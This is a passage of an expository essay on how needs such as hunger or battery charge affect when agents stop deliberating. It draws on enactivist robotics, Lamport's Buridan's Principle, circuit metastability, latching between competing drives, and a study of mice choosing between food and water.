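The philosopher Gilbert Ryle mocked the idea of an immaterial mind that steers the body, calling it the "ghost in the machine". Many roboticists of the 1990s had rejected a similar idea, a central planner that used a model of the world to control the robot's wheels. Rutkowska called a built-in value system a "vestigial ghost" because it kept part of that design. The robot's behaviour now depended on its body and surroundings, but a separate component still evaluated that behaviour by fixed standards.

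Rohde and Di Paolo explain why this is a practical problem. A separate judge works only while its input and output channels are intact, it can handle only situations that somebody foresaw, and it can't generate new values. Connecting it more closely to the rest of the agent causes a different problem, because the meaning of its signal may then change as behaviour changes. This happened to their light-seeking agent, which ended up steering away from lights. In later runs, they let the neuron that estimated success send signals to the rest of the network. In some agents, light-seeking came to depend on this neuron because it helped them turn left. A scientist recording the neuron would have seen its activity rise and fall with success, and might have mistaken part of the steering mechanism for a judge.

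A battery gauge is less prone to this second problem because it measures charge directly, whereas Rohde and Di Paolo's agent inferred its success from sensors whose readings depended on how it drove. But the gauge still has the first problem, since it doesn't detect a cracked wheel.

Di Paolo and Iizuka built a deliberately unsatisfactory agent to make the same criticism. An external signal determined whether it caught falling circles and avoided diamonds or did the reverse. They then replaced the signal with a small oscillating circuit inside the agent. When an object came into view, the circuit settled on one instruction or the other, depending on where it was in its cycle. The agent now seemed to choose its own targets, and an observer might have called it capricious. Di Paolo and Iizuka point out that the circuit could just as well have operated the agent by remote control from another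 room. Moving the controller inside did not make the goals the agent's own. Such a circuit might still work quite well as a cure for deadlock, because it picks an instruction without comparing the options, and an agent can settle on a goal that isn't its own.

### Preferences without a value module

In *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) describe the alternative. Their agent is a simulated two-wheeled robot with sensors for two kinds of light, A and B, and a network of ten artificial neurons. The homeostatic variables are the neurons' firing rates, which run from 0 to 1. Each internal neuron has two acceptable ranges, 0.15 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.85. Its incoming connections change only when its firing rate is outside both ranges, in a way that tends to bring the rate back. The idea comes from the homeostat, a machine built by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby that rearranged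 itself whenever its variables went out of bounds.

Iizuka and Di Paolo used simulated evolution to link these ranges to behaviour. Agents scored well if they reached the right light while their neurons stayed in the ranges assigned to that light. When both lights were present, one blinked, and the agent had to go to the steady one. Iizuka and Di Paolo then showed one successful agent 100 pairs of steady lights, one pair after another in varying positions, so nothing marked either light as the right choice.

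The agent wandered past the first pair of lights while its connections settled. After that it always went to one light or the other. It approached B for roughly the first 25 presentations and A for about the next 35. It changed its preference four times in all, more than the average of 1.16 over 100 runs. When the experimenters froze its connections after the 20th or the 50th presentation, it kept its current preference for the rest of the run, so it seems to have needed changing connections to switch.

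The strength of the preference varied too. The experimenters restarted the agent from the same internal state with the lights in many different positions. At the 20th presentation, it went to B in almost every arrangement, even when A was directly in front of it. At the 25th, when its preference was changing, its choice depended on where the lights were.

A lasting preference isn't always sensible. In one test, Iizuka and Di Paolo removed light A while the agent was on its way there and left B where it was. For most of the removal times they tried, the agent did not go to B, although it had evolved to approach a light presented alone. If the lights had been food, it would have ignored the only food available. In another test, they swapped the two lights during the approach. After an early swap the agent followed A to its new position, and after a late one it went to B. Swaps at around step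 340 of a 750-step journey produced a mixture of both behaviours. They did not investigate this further, but we would expect some indecision at a boundary like this one because of Lamport's theorem.

The experiment shows that an agent can have a lasting preference without a module that stores it. It is weak evidence that needs require a mortal body, because this agent cannot die and its firing rates have no metabolic decay. The agent also reacts to lights without planning, so there is no deliberation for a need to cut short. Di Paolo and Iizuka say that it is not yet autonomous. Its designers chose the acceptable ranges, and only its evolutionary history connects those ranges with lights, whereas an animal's metabolism links its hunger directly to its search for food. The model also gives some support to the view that needs don't require a mortal body, since everything it achieves comes from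 numbers in a program affecting other numbers.

### Does it matter whether the agent can die?

Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, would draw that conclusion. For them, a number functions as hunger if it falls during delay, makes further delay worse and causes the agent to go to a charger.

The battery robot stops deliberating in response to its battery reading, whether or not it can really run down. With a squared drive and a starting deficit of 5, it stopped thinking about parcels after 3.2 seconds. Suppose a technician connects it to the mains and feeds its program false readings that fall at the usual rate. The robot can no longer run down, but it still stops after 3.2 seconds. Now suppose the technician gives it back its battery but fixes the reading at 90. The robot can run down again, but its program registers no deficit and assigns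 no penalty to time, so it keeps thinking until its motors cut out after 750 seconds, with the parcel undelivered.

Animals may depend on signals in a similar way. *Adaptive Behaviour, Autonomy and Value systems* defends the biological view, but also explains that nervous systems evolved because metabolism is sometimes too slow to cope with rapid changes. The nervous system works separately from metabolism and uses internal sensors and feelings to judge how well it is controlling the body. So even a mortal animal's decisions depend on information about its body.

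An enactivist can accept all this and reply that the dispute was never about when an agent stops deliberating. Di Paolo and Iizuka hold that autonomy depends on what a system is, not what it does. This reply is consistent, but it weakens the case that mortality prevents endless deliberation. If a mortal agent and an immortal one stop at the same moment for the same reason, mortality doesn't explain why they stop.

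The philosopher Margaret Boden takes a position between the two. Boden (1999), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, distinguishes three senses of metabolism:

| Sense of metabolism | What has it |
|---|---|
| Depending on energy to exist | Programs running on a computer, as well as robots and organisms |
| Having an individual supply of energy and spending it on behaviour | Some robots, as well as organisms |
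| Using energy to build and maintain one's own body | Organisms, but no ordinary robot |

In a longer draft of the same paper, Boden (1998) notes that Grey Walter's recharging robots would count as alive in the second sense. She argues that life requires the third, so neither those robots nor a computer pet with simulated glucose is alive. She also thinks it is unnecessary and confusing to describe all living things as cognitive, as Maturana and Varela do. Her argument is about life, and it leaves open whether something that isn't alive could have a need that affects its decisions.

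Boden also gives a reason to doubt Jonas's contrast between organisms and machines. A robot with a flat battery can wait unchanged until someone recharges it, which Froese and Ziemke take as a sign that its existence never depended on its activity. But a frozen spore might also be completely inactive for centuries, and biologists would not call it dead if it could still revive. Maturana and Varela insist that any interruption of autopoiesis is death, while Boden allows that metabolism might stop and start again. If she is right, being able to switch a robot off and on doesn't prove that it has no needs.

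A robot with a real battery has metabolism in Boden's second sense. It can't restore its charge by editing a number, and the charge falls faster when its computer works harder. We could also make a flat battery erase the robot's skills by storing everything it learns in memory that needs constant power. But this would shorten its deliberation only if its program took the possible loss into account.

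A self-maintaining body might make more difference against a danger that nobody anticipated. Froese and Ziemke observe that ordinary homeostasis protects only the variables it regulates. Everything else is vulnerable, including the regulating mechanism. An autopoietic system regulates its whole organization, so they expect it to be more generally robust.

An experiment could test this. Suppose damp air slowly corrodes the charging contacts of two machines, and their designers have provided no variable for corrosion. One is a conventional robot that learns from experience, and the other continually rebuilds its own parts. We would give both the same planning tasks and record whether each spends less time planning as the corrosion gets worse, and whether it then does something useful about the corrosion. If only the self-maintaining machine did both, and the two were otherwise equally capable,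 that would be evidence that self-maintenance supplies something a designed variable lacks. If the conventional robot did equally well, the causal role of its variables would be enough. Feeding identical signals to identical programs could not test this, because the two machines would then behave alike whatever their bodies were made of.

The main obstacle is building the second machine. Froese and Ziemke thought a fully metabolizing agent would be impractical, and perhaps impossible, to design. Its designer would have to create conditions in which an agent could form itself, which they call the hard problem of enactive AI. Di Paolo and Iizuka suggest that full autopoiesis may not be necessary, and that a pattern of neural activity and behaviour might itself be precarious. A simple example would be a habit that fades unless the agent keeps practising it, which an ordinary robot could have.

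## Whether a growing need can guarantee a decision

Physics limits how reliably an animal or a robot with a battery gauge can choose between nearly equal options. Lamport calls this limit Buridan's Principle in a paper he wrote in 1984 and published in 2012. According to the principle, no mechanism is certain to choose between separate outcomes, such as left and right, by a fixed deadline if the choice depends on a continuously varying input, such as a distance. This is true however distant the deadline is.

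### The proof

Put one bale of hay at position 0 and the other at position 1, with the ass at a starting position *x* between them. Let *A*ₜ(*x*) be the ass's position after *t* seconds. For simplicity, assume that an ass that reaches a bale stays there. Then *A*ₜ(0) = 0 and *A*ₜ(1) = 1 at every time *t*.

The proof's main assumption is that *A*ₜ(*x*) is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the starting position makes only a tiny difference to where the ass is at time *t*. As *x* increases from 0 to 1, *A*ₜ(*x*) therefore goes from 0 to 1 without jumping and passes through every value in between. So from some starting position, the ass is at 0.5 after *t* seconds and has reached neither bale. A small range of starting positions around that one also leaves it between the bales.

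This is true for any *t*, including one long enough for the ass to starve. The ass therefore dies if it starts anywhere within some range of positions. Lamport thinks we never see this happen because the range is too small to hit, even on purpose.

### Why hunger is no escape

Hunger can't guarantee that the ass will eventually choose. Hunger is part of the ass's physical state, so the ass's position, *A*ₜ(*x*), already reflects its full effect. Hunger can change how *A*ₜ(*x*) varies between 0 and 1, but it can't make *A*ₜ(*x*) jump.

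Suppose we design an ass that feels a stronger pull to the left as it gets hungrier. If it starts exactly in the middle, it now walks left and eats. If it starts beside the right-hand bale, it still eats there. But the range of fatal starting positions has only moved. From somewhere between these two positions, the ass heads right, slows down as the leftward pull grows, and is still between the bales when it starves.

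An ass that always went left would not starve, but only because it would have no decision to make. Lamport points out that such fixed rules are impractical, since a driver who always waited for the train would sit at the crossing even if the train were an hour away.

### Noise and rules for the undecided

Random disturbances don't guarantee that a tie will be broken. People often argue that they do, because tiny vibrations stop anyone from balancing a ball on a knife edge. Lamport agrees that noise prevents anyone from starving the ass deliberately. But the ass could still starve by accident, because a random push is as likely to steady a ball that was about to fall as to knock off one that was balanced.

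Another common reply is to give the ass a rule, such as "go left if you can't decide". The ass must then decide whether it is unable to decide, and that question has borderline cases too. Lamport found the same flaw in a 2008 *New York Times* article that proposed a coin toss for very close elections, to avoid lawsuits over the exact count. If "very close" meant a margin of under 100 votes, lawyers would argue over whether the margin was 99 or 101.

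Lamport and Palais (2017), in *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, give a more general proof, first circulated in 1976. Their input is a whole history of signals instead of one starting position, so it can include noise or hunger that changes while the device is deciding. They also defend the assumption of continuity against an objection based on the flip-flop, a circuit that stores a single 0 or 1. A flip-flop always settles into one of two states, but they argue that only this final state jumps. Similarly, a ball released near the top of a ridge ends up in one valley or the other, but after three seconds it could be anywhere in between.

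Lamport is less sure that continuity holds in quantum physics, though the principle still held for the one quantum device he analysed. In 1991, James Anderson and Mohamed Gouda showed, without assuming continuity, that computer circuits can get stuck. No experiment could prove that a decision might take forever, and Lamport concludes that in practice it may occasionally take much longer than usual. A circuit that normally decides within a microsecond can hang for milliseconds in a specially designed test.

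### What urgency does achieve

A growing need can still make deadlock extremely rare. Let *x* now stand for a robot's preference between two chargers, where −1 means it goes left, 1 means it goes right, and 0 is an exact tie. Suppose any slight preference strengthens itself at a rate λ, which represents urgency:

d*x*/d*t* = λ*x*

After *t* seconds, the preference is its starting value multiplied by e^(λ*t*). The robot is still undecided at time *T* only if it started within e^(−λ*T*) of zero. If starting preferences are spread evenly between −1 and 1, then

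chance of still being undecided = e^(−λ*T*).

With λ = 1 and a deadline of 10 seconds, the chance is about 4.5 in 100,000. If the robot's need makes λ climb steadily from 1 to 3 over those 10 seconds, the chance falls to about 2 in a billion. But a robot that starts at exactly zero stays there however urgent its need becomes, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

The chance of a decision depends on the average value of λ, so a constant urgency of 2 works as well as one that climbs from 1 to 3. A need that becomes urgent only at the last moment works badly. If λ is 0.1 for nine seconds and 3 for the tenth, the robot is still undecided after those ten seconds about 2% of the time.

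In the model, hunger that makes both bales more attractive speeds up the ass's choice if it multiplies the difference between their values, but not if it only adds the same amount to both. If the bales are worth 5.00 and 5.01, doubling both values increases the difference from 0.01 to 0.02, while adding 10 to each leaves it at 0.01.

Computer chips follow the same equation. A flip-flop can become **metastable**, or stuck between 0 and 1, if its input changes just as the flip-flop samples it. *Metastability and Synchronizers* (Ginosar, 2011) gives an example of a flip-flop that enters this state two million times a second. The chance that it is still metastable falls so quickly that a chip that waits a billionth of a second before using the result should fail about once in 4 × 10²⁹ years. In another example, with low voltage and high temperature, the chip fails about once a minute. Allowing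 three clock cycles for the flip-flop to settle instead of one extends that to about once in 1,000 years. Engineers can't remove the risk, but they can usually make it negligible by allowing a little more time.

### Robots that pay attention to a deadlock

Roboticists have used this kind of growing urgency to break ties. Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, built a robot that must pass an approaching person on the left or the right. Its preference for one side strengthens itself in proportion to its attention, which rises as the person gets closer, and fades at a constant rate. Near a tie, the preference grows at the rate

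λ = −*d* + α*u*,

where *d* is the rate of fading, *u* is attention and α sets how strongly the preference reinforces itself. In one of their simulations *d* and α are both 0.1, so the critical level of attention is 1. Below it, λ is negative and any slight preference shrinks back towards a tie. A need connected to a choice in this way would do nothing to break a deadlock until it passed the critical level.

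Above that level, the robot quickly commits to one side even if it has no reason to prefer that side. Experiments with people supported the analysis. Cathcart and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that the robot breaks deadlock. But an exact tie is still a possible resting state in their equation, and the closer the robot starts to a tie, the longer it takes to leave. A tie is therefore guaranteed to be unstable, but the robot isn't guaranteed to decide by a given time.

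*Think Deep and Fast* (2024) proves a similar theorem, called "Guaranteed Indecision Breaking", which shows that an arbitrarily small bias is enough to move the agent away from neutral at an exponential rate. But a bias can also shift the balance point, as it did for the ass that was pulled to the left. Strong urgency can also lock in an early mistake. Cathcart and colleagues note that when attention is high enough, a robot biased towards the left keeps going right if it has already started that way.

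Two planes on automatic avoidance can also get stuck flying side by side, each blocking the other, when they try to pass on conflicting sides. In *Integrating Opinion Dynamics into Safety Control for Decentralized Airplane Encounter Resolution*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) make each plane's attention rise when its bearing to the other stops changing. In their simulations, the planes then agreed on a side quickly and safely without communicating. A plane can detect this lack of progress, and so break the tie, without running low on fuel.

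Lamport also argued that if two planes can't stop and must continue to their destinations, some starting conditions lead to a collision. Automatic avoidance prevents the crash by allowing a delay of uncertain length. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can likewise avoid a crash by stopping in front of it, but he could then in principle sit there forever.

Tossing coins can make matters worse when two agents have to choose the same option. *Buridan's ass in coordination games* considers two players who are paid only if their choices match, and whose choices shift gradually as the payoffs change. If the players switch from favouring one option to favouring the other, then at some payoff one of them is effectively tossing a fair coin, and they match only half the time. If both players see the same random number, they can switch together nearly every time.

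### Programs that count steps

A digital program that works only with stored numbers can avoid the problem by counting its steps and going left when the count reaches 1,000. This works because the count is always a definite whole number. Token caps on language models work the same way.

A growing need can also guarantee that such a program stops deliberating. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot planner with two almost equally good first steps and a small cost for committing to either. Each time it replans, waiting looks slightly better than moving, so it never moves. Suppose waiting looks better by 0.2 points, and we add a penalty for waiting that starts at zero and grows by 0.01 points at every replan. After 21 replans the penalty is 0.21 and the planner moves, though a fixed penalty of 0.21 would have made it move at once.

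The same problem arises wherever a program has to turn a continuous signal into a discrete one. A battery's charge varies continuously, but a low-battery alarm is either on or off. A latch, which keeps a drive in control until its need is well satisfied, has this problem at each of its two thresholds. Lamport explains that if 0 volts stands for 0 and 5 volts for 1, some circuits may read 2.5 volts as 0 and others as 1. Ginosar describes a spacecraft whose power supply blew up during testing because two circuits had read the same signal differently and too many units switched on at once.

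A circuit can't reliably signal that this is happening. *Metastability-Containing Circuits* (2016) cites Leonard Marino's proof that no digital circuit can reliably avoid, resolve or even detect metastability. This result is the equivalent for circuits of Lamport's reply about rules for the undecided.

*Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition* (2026) explains that designers can still use circuits that keep the uncertainty from spreading, although in general these need to be exponentially larger. Choosing a suitable code also helps. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so a gauge caught between them could have all four digits in doubt. In a Gray code, where neighbouring numbers differ in only one digit, 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100, so the reading can only be 7 or 8. That is accurate enough for a battery gauge, but a robot that must turn left or right still has to resolve the uncertain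 digit.

### Indecision in people

Lamport notices the problem in himself when a traffic light turns yellow and, for a fraction of a second, he can't decide whether to stop. He suspects that this indecision causes some serious accidents, but nobody knows how often. He also found a psychology paper whose formula for decision times went to infinity at an exact tie, but the curve drawn in the paper had a finite maximum.

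One philosopher has since extended Lamport and Palais's proof to ordinary activities such as walking, listening and choosing a snack. On this argument, people are never *necessarily* decisive, because no time limit is long enough to guarantee a choice. This could affect how we assign blame, since someone who fails to act may have been stuck in indecision that nobody could rule out. But the proof alone can't excuse a particular person, because it is consistent with such indecision occurring once in a thousand decisions or once in a trillion.

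People seem to have a way of breaking ties. The Society for Neuroscience's *Buridan's Donkey* (2018) describes a brain-imaging and eye-tracking study which found that people's preferences change while they choose between two equally attractive options. This resembles the robot's self-strengthening preference, which usually settles a near-tie quickly but has no maximum decision time.

### Ending by choice and ending by exhaustion

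Metabolic decay guarantees that an agent's deliberation will end, because an agent that never recharges eventually stops working. But the deliberation can end without a decision. The battery robot runs for 800 seconds on a full charge. It might choose a charger after 20 seconds, or it might still be comparing chargers when its motors cut out, as the ass is still deliberating when it starves.

Decay will eventually exhaust an agent that does nothing, but it makes a choice more likely only if the need affects the agent's preference. With λ = 1, the chance that a near-tie would last 800 seconds is negligible. With λ = 0, a robot that starts undecided stays undecided until its battery runs out, however fast the charge falls.

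The choice also has to come early enough to be useful. If the nearest charger is 60 seconds away and driving uses the same power as thinking, the robot has to decide within 740 seconds. If it decides at 750 seconds, it will run out of power 10 seconds before reaching the charger.

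## Several needs at once: how they cause dithering and what stops it

A robot that only has to recharge can pick a charger and stay there until its battery is full. An agent with two needs must also decide when to leave. If it always serves whichever need is larger at the moment, it may spend most of its time walking between the places that meet them.

### Tracing two needs

Suppose an agent's hunger and thirst each rise by 1 every step. Each step of eating removes 3 points of hunger, and each step of drinking removes 3 points of thirst. Food and water are five steps apart, and the agent dies if either need reaches 100. It starts beside the food and always acts to reduce the larger need.

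| Step | What the agent does | Hunger | Thirst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts beside the food | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | Eats | 4 | 6 |
| 2–6 | Walks to the water | 9 | 11 |
| 7 | Drinks | 10 | 9 |
| 8–12 | Walks to the food | 15 | 14 |
| 13 | Eats | 13 | 15 |
| 14–18 | Walks to the water | 18 | 20 |

Every 12 steps, the agent eats once, drinks once and walks for ten steps, and both needs end up 9 points higher. It dies of thirst at step 125, after spending 104 steps walking. If it had never moved or eaten, it would have lasted 94 steps.

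This agent never hesitates, and every choice is correct by its own rule, but it ends each visit too soon. If it took *n* mouthfuls per visit, a round trip would last 2*n* + 10 steps and add that many points to each need, while the mouthfuls would remove 3*n* points from each. The needs stop climbing only when 3*n* is at least 2*n* + 10, so the agent must take at least ten mouthfuls per visit.

Making the needs more pressing doesn't help. Squaring both deficits leaves the larger one larger, so the agent would behave the same way. If the needs rose by 1.2 points a step instead of 1, the agent would have to take 20 mouthfuls per visit, and at 1.5 points no number would be enough. Faster metabolic decay gives an agent with one need a stronger reason to act, but it leaves this agent less time to walk between food and water.

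### Latches, strict and flexible

A latch keeps the agent on one need for longer. Bryson defines it as two thresholds and one bit of memory. When a need reaches the upper threshold, its drive takes control and keeps it until the need falls to the lower one. Between the thresholds, the bit records whether the drive is already in control. At a hunger of 12, an agent may therefore keep eating if it is in the middle of a meal, or carry on with something else if it ate recently.

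With thresholds of 20 and 5, the agent in the example settles into a steady routine. It reaches the food with a hunger of 25 and a thirst of 10. After five mouthfuls both needs are 15, and without a latch it would leave after the next one. The latch keeps it eating for ten mouthfuls in total, which brings hunger down to 5 and thirst up to 20. The agent then walks to the water and drinks in the same way. It now spends a third of its time walking, and neither need rises above 25.

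The persistence has to be strong enough. Suppose the agent has no latch and leaves only when the other need is larger by a set margin. A margin of 6 keeps it at the food for four mouthfuls, and both needs still climb by 6 points every 18 steps. The margin has to be 15 for the agent to take ten mouthfuls.

In *Flexible latching*, Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010) found a similar effect in simulated primates. Their five agents had to eat and drink to survive, and could groom each other or explore in any spare time. Each began looking for food or water when its store of either fell below 200 units. An agent without a latch stopped as soon as the store was back at 200, while an agent with one continued until it had built up a reserve. The table shows how many of the 5,000 time steps an average agent spent on each activity.

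| Reserve | Eating | Drinking | Grooming | Exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 443 | 443 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 units | 452 | 452 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 units | 478 | 479 | 454 | 1,414 |
| 100 units | 494 | 498 | 468 | 2,037 |

The agents without a latch spent about 82% of their time finding and walking to things, almost the same share as the agent in the worked example. They survived because they started with large stores and each mouthful replaced eleven steps' worth of decay. But dithering left them no time for anything except staying alive, which would be a serious fault in a robot built to deliver parcels.

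A latch can also make an agent persist too long with one need. Rohlfshagen and Bryson describe a monkey whose grooming partner walks off just before it has had enough, and which may then spend five minutes chasing another partner for the last five seconds of grooming. To measure this effect, they forced agents to leave their food or water partway through and go to a different source. An agent with an ordinary latch, which they call strict, always went on to finish eating or drinking.

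Their **flexible latch** lets an interrupted agent reconsider. It adds a third threshold between the other two. If the agent has passed this threshold when it is interrupted, it treats the need as satisfied. Results were best when the threshold was set as low as possible, so that any interruption led the agent to compare its needs again. The next table gives the steps spent exploring, with a reserve of 100 units.

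| Interruptions | Strict latch | Flexible latch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,119 | 1,723 |
| 3 | 57 | 1,458 |
| 5 | 0 | 1,222 |

The flexible latch also reduced deaths when Rohlfshagen and Bryson set the thresholds too low for safety, but performance still fell as interruptions increased. They recommend giving an agent only a few top-level goals, since urgent needs can interrupt each other.

Rohlfshagen and Bryson acknowledge that some designers rely on a planner to prevent dithering. A planner could work out that ten mouthfuls are enough, but they object that reasoning about time and distant rewards is difficult even for sophisticated systems. Using a planner would also bring back the question of how long to plan. They suggest that an agent able to deliberate could do so when something interrupts it, instead of at every step. A flexible latch would then limit how often the agent reconsiders what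 to do, though not how long it thinks each time.

### Pleasure as a reason to stay

Lewis and Cañamero tried to produce persistence with a simulated hormone in their humanoid robot. When the robot compares its needs, it gives a weight, α, to food or drink in view. A higher α favours whatever the robot can see, which is usually what it is already eating.

For example, suppose the food deficit is 20, the drink deficit is 24, and only food is in view, with a cue of 1. If α is 0.1, the motivation to eat is 20 + (20 × 0.1 × 1) = 22, so the robot leaves to find a drink. If α is 0.35, the motivation is 27 and the robot stays.

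In one version of the robot, α rose and fell with a "pleasure" hormone. The program released this hormone when the robot's situation began to improve, such as when it took its first bite after a long search. A typical bite raised α from its background level of 0.1 to 0.26, and half of that rise wore off in 3.3 seconds. In the example, the motivation to eat would jump to 25.2 and then fall to about 23.6, so the robot would leave unless it took another bite.

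Lewis and Cañamero compared this version with three robots whose α never changed. In an open arena with plenty of food and drink, every robot survived the full six minutes. They then put a box in the middle, with food on one side and drink on the other, and ran each version ten times.

| Setting of α | Deaths in ten runs | Average discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 9 | 65.7 |
| Always 0.35 | 2 | 52.8 |
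| Always 0.6 | 4 | 50.6 |
| Set by the hormone | 5 | 61.9 |

The robot with the lowest α had the same needs as the others but nearly always died, because it left its food and drink too early. Each robot had only ten runs, so the differences between the other three could easily be due to chance. Still, nothing suggests that the hormone did better than a constant medium setting. Lewis and Cañamero point out that they had not tuned the hormone.

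The robot with the highest α had the lowest average discomfort but died more often than the one with the medium α. A robot dies when its worst need reaches the limit, even if its other need is fully satisfied. A designer who chose by average discomfort would have picked a riskier robot.

Raising a constant α makes a robot more persistent, but also more easily distracted by food it doesn't yet need. The hormone increased persistence without making the robot much more distractible, because the hormone level is high mainly while the robot is eating or drinking.

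In a third experiment, food was plentiful and drink was scarce. Four of ten robots died with the ordinary hormone. When drinking released an extra dose, regardless of how thirsty the robot was or how much good the drink did, one of ten died. When eating released the extra dose instead, three died. These numbers are also small, but they suggest that enjoying the taste of something scarce can help a robot survive by making it stay longer.

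### When one place helps and harms

Food and water compete only for the agent's time, but two needs conflict more directly when satisfying one makes the other worse. Stovold and colleagues tested this with a small wheeled robot in an arena about two metres long. A red lamp marked a place where the robot could charge but would also heat up. The robot failed if its charge ran out or its temperature reached 55. Both values were simulated so that a real flat battery wouldn't destroy the data.

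Under the lamp, charge rose by 0.3 at each update and temperature rose by 1.3. Elsewhere, charge fell by 0.1 and temperature by 0.8. The robot therefore had to spend at least 25% of its time under the lamp to keep its charge from falling over time, but no more than about 38% to keep its temperature from rising.

The robot used a flock of simulated agents inside its program to choose what to do. The flock moved between two points, one for each need, and each point's pull depended on the matching sensor. The agents also followed their neighbours and headed for a goal some way in front of them, which they updated only every 25 time steps. This gave the flock some momentum, so it didn't turn at every small change in charge or temperature.

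Stovold and colleagues compared this controller with one that used fixed thresholds, a charge of 2.5 and a temperature of 25. In runs of up to 29 minutes, the robot with the flock failed once in 13 attempts, and the robot with fixed thresholds failed six times. The robot with fixed thresholds had only one for each need, so it had no latch. The result shows that the flock is better than a single threshold for each need, but a pair of thresholds might have done just as well.

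Other engineers have copied the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help animals select actions. Girard, Cuzin and colleagues (2003), in *A basal ganglia inspired model of action selection*, tested a model of them in a robot that had to survive in a laboratory arena. They compared it with "winner-takes-all" selection, in which the strongest signal always gets control, much as the larger need does in the worked example. The model avoided dithering and saved energy. Girard and colleagues attribute this partly to simulated loops that connect the basal ganglia to the thalamus and the cortex. Such a loop can feed the signal for the current action back into itself, so a competing signal has to be stronger by some margin to take over.

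This kind of selection can still break down. Prescott, Gonzalez and colleagues (2006) report in *A robot model of the basal ganglia* that their robot chose well under a wide range of conditions, but when several options were strongly attractive at once, its behaviour sometimes disintegrated in ways that resembled that of animals in conflict. Letting every need grow until the agent has to act could create that situation.

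The simulated lizard in *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* (2025) balances more needs: temperature, energy, hydration, security and mating. It was more efficient and stable than a version that couldn't sense its internal state. This shows that sensing needs is useful, but an agent can sense its needs perfectly and still dither, as the one in the worked example does.

### Hungry and thirsty mice

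Aristotle wondered whether a person who was equally hungry and thirsty would be stuck between food and drink. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, put mice in that position. They restricted the food and water of 15 mice, held each mouse's head still, and placed two spouts at equal distances from its mouth, one for water and the other for salted liquid food. A certain smell meant that both were available, and the mouse's first lick decided which it got. Each mouse made hundreds of these choices in a session, until it was no longer hungry or thirsty.

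The mice chose food many times in a row, suddenly switched to water for another long run, and later switched back. This behavior fit none of the three strategies Richman and colleagues considered. A mouse could have satisfied one need completely and then turned to the other, served the larger need until the two were equal and then alternated regularly, or chosen at random each time.

The switches seemed to happen by chance. Run lengths fitted a process in which the mouse has about a 6% chance of switching after each choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices. When hunger and thirst were roughly balanced, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time. A stronger opposing need made switching more likely, but the previous choice predicted the next one better than the needs did. Richman and colleagues could not measure hunger or thirst directly, so they estimated each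 from how much the mouse went on to eat or drink before it stopped.

Switching between the spouts took no walking, so the mice were not persisting to avoid travel. Mice that could move freely behaved the same way, and switching added no distance for them either, because they had to cross a chamber for every reward, whichever one they chose. Persistence may still have evolved because food and water are usually far apart in nature.

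Runs of this length would save the agent in the worked example, which needs at least ten mouthfuls per visit. A fixed 6% chance of switching would still be risky, because about one run in 150 would last more than 80 mouthfuls while the other need kept rising. Mice reduce this risk by switching more readily as the other need grows.

Richman and colleagues also recorded from many parts of the brain at once, using four probes with 1,536 channels in total. In the second before the smell arrived, about 20% of the neurons carried information about what the mouse would choose next. These neurons were spread across many regions, and their combined activity predicted the choice accurately. The prediction became less reliable just before a switch. No single region seemed to control the switches, though the probes sampled only a small part of the brain.

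To explain this, the researchers pictured the state of the brain as a ball on a landscape with two hollows, one for food and one for water. Hunger deepens the food hollow and thirst deepens the water hollow. The ball's movement is

velocity = pull of the slope + random noise.

The ball usually stays in its hollow, but noise occasionally pushes it over the ridge into the other hollow. The mouse chooses food or water depending on which hollow the ball is in when the smell arrives. With too much noise the mouse would switch constantly, and with too little it would get stuck on one choice.

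The model predicted that a mouse would be more likely to switch after a longer wait between choices, even if its needs hadn't changed, and the mice in the experiment did this. It also predicted the effects of artificial thirst. When the researchers used light to activate thirst neurons for ten seconds, hungry mice sometimes switched to water and sometimes kept eating. Those that switched often kept drinking for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

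On this account, Buridan's ass has usually settled on a goal before anyone offers it hay. If it is on the ridge between two goals, noise pushes it toward one of them, though not by any guaranteed deadline. The experiment shows how a brain keeps to a goal, but not how it stops deliberating about one, because the smell lasted at most a second and a half and the mice had nothing to work out.

### Is slow chemistry the missing machinery?

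Need contributes to persistence in the mouse model, because a hungrier mouse has a deeper food hollow and is less likely to leave it. But the depths of the two hollows only show which need is larger. The mouse keeps eating because the ball is already in the food hollow, and the ball's position records what the mouse has been doing. Bryson's latch keeps a similar record in its one bit, and Lewis and Cañamero's robot keeps one in its hormone level. The agent that walked itself to death measured its hunger and thirst accurately but kept no record of what it had been doing.

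A defender of bodily needs can reply that this machinery is part of the body. Bryson argues that chemical signals are the oldest biological way of selecting actions, and that complex animals keep them because they prevent dithering. Electrical signals in the brain change within tens of milliseconds, but hormones can last for minutes, about as long as a meal. Rohlfshagen and Bryson suggest that drives and emotions may themselves be a chemical latching system. If so, an animal's hunger already includes the persistence that an engineer leaves out by copying only the falling number.

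The worked example gives this reply some support, since it shows that a slow body can prevent dithering by accident. Suppose the agent feels the effect of each mouthful five steps late. When it leaves the food, it has yet to feel its last five mouthfuls, so its hunger keeps falling as it walks. By the time it reaches the water, its thirst is much greater than its hunger. It then drinks five times before it feels any benefit, and several more times before hunger is the larger need again. It settles at 11 mouthfuls per visit, one more than it needs, without any latch.

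Mice don't seem to work in this simple way. A fixed delay would make them alternate regularly, and Richman and colleagues ruled out that pattern. Slow chemistry could still be involved, and the researchers suggest that chemicals released widely in the brain might reshape the landscape. At the pace of their experiment, an average run lasted roughly two minutes, which fits Bryson's timescale for hormones. But none of these studies measured a hormone and showed that it kept an animal at its food. Bryson's claim about why hormones survived in evolution remains a hypothesis.

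Even if this explanation is correct, an artificial agent doesn't need the chemistry. A programmer can add a delay or a latch in a few lines of code, and neither has to be connected to a need. An office program that sorts email and writes reports might lose several minutes each time it changes task, because it has to reload its files. If it always turned to the more overdue job, it could dither as badly as the hungry and thirsty agent. A latch would help it in the same way, even though it has no bodily needs.

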